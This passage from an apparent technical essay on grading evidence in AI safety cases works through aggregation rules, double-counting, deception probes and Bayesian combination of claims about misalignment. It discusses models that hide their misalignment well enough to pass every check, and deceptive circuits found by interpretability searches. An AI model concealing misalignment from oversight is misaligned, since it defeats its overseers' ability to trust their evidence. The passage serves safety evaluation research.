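| Weakest link | Very low | Coverage of M is high and detection of planted circuits is moderate, but evidence that natural circuits resemble them is very low |

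The rules differ mainly on whether good evidence on planted circuits can make up for having no evidence on natural ones. It can under added steps or this lookup table, but not under the other three rules. The table is also more lenient than the steps because it has no column for rival explanations, so a weakness there doesn't affect the grade.

The choice of rule would also affect what the developer does next. If reviewers add steps, the developer could test its search on networks with known circuits and perhaps earn "moderate" without learning anything about natural deception. Under a gate or weakest-link rule, that work wouldn't change the grade. To raise it, the developer would have to find a natural deceptive circuit or give reviewers some other good reason to think that natural circuits resemble planted ones.

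The stricter rules seem more suitable for the no-circuit claim. If natural circuits look nothing like planted ones, the 30 successes provide almost no evidence about M, however carefully the developer achieved them. Adding steps makes more sense for a claim like "circuit C produces refusals", where a small sample or an unusual set of prompts weakens the evidence without making it irrelevant.

Fixed thresholds can also make a grade change abruptly. If the search had missed one of the 30 planted circuits, the upper bound on its miss rate would have risen from 9.5% to about 15%. The grade from adding steps would then fall from "low" to "very low", and the grade from the lookup table would fall two levels, from "moderate" to "very low". Reviewers could soften this by reporting the bound next to the grade.

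### Counting one weakness twice

The worked example may already count one weakness twice. If the search detects only traces of narrow training, that would be a reason to expect it to miss natural circuits. A reviewer could reasonably treat the two weaknesses as one and lower the grade only once, to "moderate". The number of steps the grade drops therefore depends partly on how reviewers separate one weakness from another.

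The same thing can happen when a graded claim enters a safety case. Suppose reviewers treat "moderate" as 80% confidence and "low" as 60%. They lower M's grade from "moderate" to "low" because natural circuits may differ from planted ones. A second team then sees the same doubt in the list of open defeaters and subtracts another 20 points, leaving 40%. The doubt could also go uncounted if each team assumes the other has already accounted for it.

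A shared list would prevent both mistakes. Each weakness would have one entry, marked to show whether it lowered the grade or remains open as a defeater. Reviewers could still show an open doubt next to the grade it had lowered, as long as they marked it "already counted".

### When the order of moves matters

On a scale with a lowest and a highest level, the final grade can depend on the order in which reviewers apply their reasons. Suppose a claim starts at "moderate" and has three reasons to lower the grade and two to raise it.

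| Order | Steps | Final grade |
|---|---|---|
| Lower first | Moderate, low, very low, very low, then low, moderate | Moderate |
| Raise first | Moderate, high, high, then moderate, low, very low | Very low |
| Add everything up, then apply the limits | Moderate, minus three, plus two | Low |

If reviewers apply the downgrades first, the third has no effect because the claim is already at the lowest grade. If they apply the upgrades first, the second has no effect because the claim is already at the highest. The same five reasons can therefore produce three different grades.

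Adding up all the upgrades and downgrades before applying the limits removes the problem. Another option is to restrict when upgrades apply. Under GRADE, for example, reviewers can't raise a grade for a large effect after lowering it for risk of bias. Either works, but the scheme has to specify one, or a developer could choose the order that gives the better grade.

### Two probes trained on the same data

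A developer can easily claim the upgrade for agreement when the evidence doesn't justify it. Suppose the developer trains two deception probes on the same examples and tests both on 100 answers known to be deceptive. Each probe misses 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss about 4 of the same answers, but suppose they both miss 18. The second probe then catches only 2 of the 20 the first missed, far fewer than the half the rule requires, so the two should count as one line of evidence.

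Even this check can fail if the test examples share a flaw with the training examples. If both sets label role-play as deception, two probes could make different mistakes on the test and still miss the same real lies. The developer would need test examples from another source.

Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised. Looking and weighing are different methods, but only a magnet would tell the filings apart. Similarly, a second interpretability method adds most when it can detect something the first can't.

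The search also found all 30 planted circuits, which leaves no misses on which to test a second method. The developer would have to build harder model organisms, including some that the search misses, before it could show that another method makes up for the search's weaknesses.

### Grades after retraining

A grade for one release of M shouldn't carry over automatically to the next, because an update could create a deceptive circuit that wasn't there when the earlier release was searched. If each weekly update had a 1% chance of creating one, the chance that at least one update had done so after a year would be about 41%. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.

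The simplest rule is that the grade lapses when the developer changes the model. Readers would see "no current grade", along with the old grade and its date. The rule requires a clear record of what the old grade covered. In their hypothetical medical audit, Lan and colleagues have the auditors record the exact version of the model, the code, the random seeds and the evaluation data before they test anything.

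Some of the evidence might still apply after a small update. The 30 model organisms tested the search method as well as supporting a claim about M, so the developer may not have to rebuild all of them. But if the developer built them from an old release, the method could perform differently on the new one. Testing 10 new organisms, even with no misses, would leave an upper bound of about 26% on the miss rate. The developer would have to justify combining them with the original 30 to stay below the 10% limit.

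### Can Claims 3.1 to 3.4 support "very unlikely"?

Anthropic supports Claim 3, that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", with two claims that use the term "unlikely" and two that use "somewhat unlikely". These four claims are separate reasons for the same conclusion, so together they could support a stronger term than any of them alone. The weakest-link rule, which would limit the conclusion to "somewhat unlikely", is for arguments whose parts must all be true.

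Suppose "unlikely" means one chance in three and "very unlikely" means at most 10%, following the climate panel's upper limits, and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%. Suppose also that a reader starts at 50% and that each term gives the probability the reader would reach after seeing only the line of evidence it is attached to.

Evidence that moves the reader from 50% to one in three changes the odds of misalignment from 1 to 1 to 1 to 2, so it multiplies them by 1/2. Evidence that moves the reader to 40% multiplies the odds by 2/3. If the four lines are independent, the combined odds are:

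1/2 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/9

Odds of 1 to 9 are a probability of 10%, so the four claims just reach "very unlikely".

Multiplying the four probabilities instead would give about 1.8%, which would be wrong. Four uninformative lines of evidence would each leave the reader at 50%, and together they should too, but multiplying would give about 6%.

The result also depends on the reader's starting probability. A reader who began at 40% would learn nothing from evidence that left them at 40%, so only the two "unlikely" claims would count, and the combined probability would be about 27%. The calculation therefore requires knowing how far each line of evidence should move a reader, as well as the probability the reader ends up with.

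The assumption of independence is the most doubtful, because many of Anthropic's claims depend on Claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities. A model that could hide from Anthropic's oversight might look safe in training, in tests and in everyday use.

In a hypothetical group of 200 models, half are misaligned. All 100 aligned models produce reassuring evidence. Of the 100 misaligned models, 10 can hide their misalignment well enough to pass every check. The four lines of evidence work independently on the other 90, and one in nine of those, or 10 models, also passes. That makes 20 misaligned models among the 120 that pass, or about 17%, which is "unlikely" on the panel's scale but not "very unlikely".

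The next table repeats the calculation with stronger meanings for Anthropic's terms. It also shows the result if all four claims depend on exactly the same evidence, in which case only the strongest claim counts.

| Meaning of "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" | Independent evidence | 10% of misaligned models can hide | Same evidence four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% and 40% | 10% | 17% | 33% |
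| 20% and 33% | 1.5% | Just over 10% | 20% |

So the four claims support "very unlikely" only if they are largely independent or if Anthropic's terms are considerably stronger than the panel's. A reader who starts well below 50% for other reasons could also reach that conclusion, but it would then depend heavily on the starting point.

More evidence of the same kind can't fully solve the problem of models that hide their misalignment. If a third of misaligned models could pass every check of this kind, a reader who began with a 50% probability of misalignment would never get below 25%, however many such checks Anthropic added.

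Interpretability could help a lot here if it caught misaligned models that behave well under observation. In the example with 20 misaligned models among 120, suppose a search of the models' internals caught half of the 20, including half of those that can hide, and raised no false alarms. Ten misaligned models would remain among 110, or about 9%, which is just low enough for "very unlikely". But the developer would have to show that the search works on models that are good at hiding, and testing it on a model organism that doesn't try to hide can't show that.
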